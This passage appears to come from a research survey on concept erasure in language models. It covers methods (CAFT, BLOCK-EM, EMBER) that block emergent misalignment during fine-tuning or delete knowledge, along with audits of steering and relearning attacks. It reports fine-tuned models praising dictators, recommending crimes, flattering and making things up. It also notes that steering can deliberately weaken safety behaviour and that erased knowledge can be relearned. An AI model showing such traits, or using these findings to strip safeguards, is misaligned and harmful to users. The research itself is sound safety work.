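Karvonen and Marks describe their edit as conceptually linked to earlier work on concept erasure, and cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, INLP, R-LACE and LEACE. They do not cite the work on fair encoders, although their problem is close to the one Zemel and colleagues began with.

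### Deleting a concept during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its trainer intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on examples of insecure code also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

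Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to block the unwanted lesson while the model learns the rest. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which implements CAFT as a comparison method, describes these steps:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual, and record how its internal vectors differ from those of the original.
2. Find the main directions in these differences, for instance with principal component analysis.
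3. Interpret the directions and choose those that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model while deleting these directions: h ← h − Q Qᵀ h, where the columns of Q are at right angles and have length 1.

INLP needs a label z for every example, whereas here a program finds the directions and a person then labels a few of them. The choice of direction can go wrong if the model uses the same direction for both the wanted task and the unwanted concept. *Inoculation Adapters* avoids part of this problem by taking the differences from a model trained to isolate the unwanted trait.

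Deleting directions during training can also prevent the model from learning the intended task. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the relevant directions before any fine-tuning by comparing a model's vectors for identical answers when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and as careful. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, another model judged 27.7% of the answers to unrelated questions to be misaligned. Deleting the directions throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while deleting the same number of random directions made no difference.

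However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give. A model that learned nothing from the data would also score zero, so the score doesn't show that the method separates the broad lesson from the narrow one. All the measurements come from one model with 14 billion parameters.

Timing also mattered. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the directions from the weights after fine-tuning, but the tendency persisted each time. In the clearest case, about 97% of the signal formed again in the directions he had removed.

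A penalty can be more selective than deletion. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, start from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites h as a combination of many features, most of which are zero for any given text. They pick features that cause misaligned answers when strengthened in the original model and reduce them when weakened in the fine-tuned one. Let s be the strength of such a feature during fine-tuning and s₀ its strength in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The training loss becomes:

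task loss + λ · average of Σ max(0, s − s₀)²

The sum runs over the chosen features. The penalty is zero as long as a feature stays at or below its original strength, so the model can still use the feature as much as it did before. For features that misalignment weakens, s and s₀ are swapped.

On six kinds of training data, including bad financial and legal advice, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.1% relative to training without the penalty. The narrow task was to give bad advice, so the model still learned to do that but mostly did not become misaligned more broadly.

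Misalignment came back with much longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that other features or layers had begun to play the same role. Encoders trained against an adversary had a similar weakness, since a new classifier could still recover z from their representations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu do not draw this comparison, and their review of related work covers interpretability and fine-tuning but not fairness research.

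### Audits of side effects

Editing one trait can affect others. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) audits a method that adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, the reverse of CAFT's deletion. The vector is meant to supply the trait during training so that the model develops less of it itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait, such as flattery or making things up, raised its frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the answers coherent but suppressed the trait only partly.

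Steering the original models against a trait while they ran brought the trait below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% in all but one case, falling to 40% when a Llama model was steered against making things up. The two methods started from different models, so the figures don't show which is better, and each figure comes from a single run. Preventative steering also mostly improved scores on safety tests, but not when the trait was flattery in Llama. Removing or shifting a direction can weaken a model's safety behavior, either accidentally or deliberately.

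Auditors also use steering to find out what training has already encouraged. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) compares the traits that open-weight models show by default with those that steering can bring out. For 16 of 17 traits relevant to a clinician, the models' natural tendencies matched what experts considered desirable. This use of steering is closer to probing than to erasure, since the auditors remove nothing permanently.

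### Deleting knowledge from a model's weights

"Concept erasure" has a second meaning in current research. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses the term for permanently changing a model's weights so that the model can no longer reliably produce knowledge about a subject, such as Harry Potter. Here a concept is a body of facts, with no label z for each input, and erasing it doesn't require preventing a classifier from recognizing that a text is about Harry Potter. For its definition, the paper cites work on deleting knowledge and none of the fairness or projection papers.

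Most earlier methods of this kind change a transformer's middle layers. Suslik and colleagues argue that they overlook the token embeddings, the vectors with which the model begins. Their method, EMBER, splits the embedding e of each token into features that several tokens share:

e = c₁ f₁ + c₂ f₂ + … + remainder

Each feature f is a direction, and each coefficient c says how much of it the token contains. EMBER allows a feature to appear in only 1% of the tokens under study, so that it is likely to represent something specific. It then looks for features that are much stronger in tokens found only in texts about the subject than in tokens found only in other texts, and a language model checks the candidates. Finally, it subtracts these features from the tokens specific to the subject:

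e ← e − δ · (sum of c · f over the chosen features)

Setting δ = 1 removes exactly the part that the features explain, but larger values often worked better. EMBER changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for any subject. Bolukbasi and colleagues also edited only selected words, but they removed the same direction from all of them.

The tests of EMBER covered 18 subjects, from the Second World War to cannabis, with multiple-choice questions on which random guessing would score 25%. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 45.8% after EMBER alone and 69.6% after replacing the same embeddings with their average, so the choice of features mattered. Adding EMBER to an earlier method called CRISP lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 26.9%.

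On open-ended questions, however, the combination answered 10.8% correctly, compared with 4.8% for CRISP alone. This may still be a good trade, because accuracy on similar subjects rose from 43.4% to 56.0%. CRISP alone apparently scored low partly because it damaged knowledge of those subjects too.

Low accuracy on such questions does not show that the knowledge is gone. Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned each edited model on a few paragraphs about the subject and asked the questions again. RMU, an earlier method, had reduced Llama's accuracy to 22.8%, slightly below guessing, but after this relearning, accuracy with the earlier methods returned to 70% to 76%. With the most resistant combination, EMBER and a related edit of the middle layers, it reached only 35%.

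Both relearning and the attacker test use a new round of training to try to undo a finished removal. RMU's result also resembles the 2018 results in which the adversaries' accuracy fell to chance but a new attacker still succeeded. However, an attacker leaves h unchanged and needs examples labelled with z, whereas relearning changes the model's weights and needs only text about the subject. A model can therefore pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might have forgotten every fact about Harry Potter and still produce an h from which a linear classifier recognizes texts about him.

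If the paragraphs used in the relearning test contain some of the answers, even a model that never knew the subject would improve, so a high score could reflect new learning instead of recovered knowledge. Telling the two apart would require a second model trained from the start without the subject, which takes a lot of compute.
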